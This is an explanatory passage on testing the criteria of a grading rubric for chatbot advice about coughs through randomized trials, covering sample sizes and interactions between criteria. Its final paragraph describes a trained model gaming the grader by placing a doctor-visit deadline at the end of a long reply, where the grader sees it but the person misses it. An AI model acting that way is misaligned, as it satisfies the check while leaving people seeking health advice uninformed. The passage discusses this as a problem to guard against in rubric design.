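Suppose a rubric for advice about coughs has ten criteria, such as naming a deadline for seeing a doctor or explaining what the doctor will check. For each conversation, the trainer tosses a separate coin for each criterion to decide whether the reply will meet it. With 6,000 people, about 3,000 get replies that meet a given criterion and about 3,000 get replies that don't, so the trainer can use the same people to test all ten. If a criterion turns out to make no difference, the trainer can stop awarding points for it.

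Groups of that size would be large enough to detect the whole effect of the advice in the invented doctor example, but a single criterion probably has a smaller effect. To detect an effect half as large, the trainer would need about 13,000 people in each of two groups. The calculation also assumes that the effect of each criterion doesn't depend on the others, but a deadline may help only people who understand why they should go to the doctor.

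Correcting a rubric this way every few months is much more practical than waiting for the result of every conversation, and luck in any one case hardly affects the rubric's weights. But the trial only measures how much a criterion helped when the chatbot met it in a particular way. A trained model may learn to put the deadline in the last line of a long reply, where the grader finds it but the person misses it. The trainer would then have to repeat the trial with the new model's replies.
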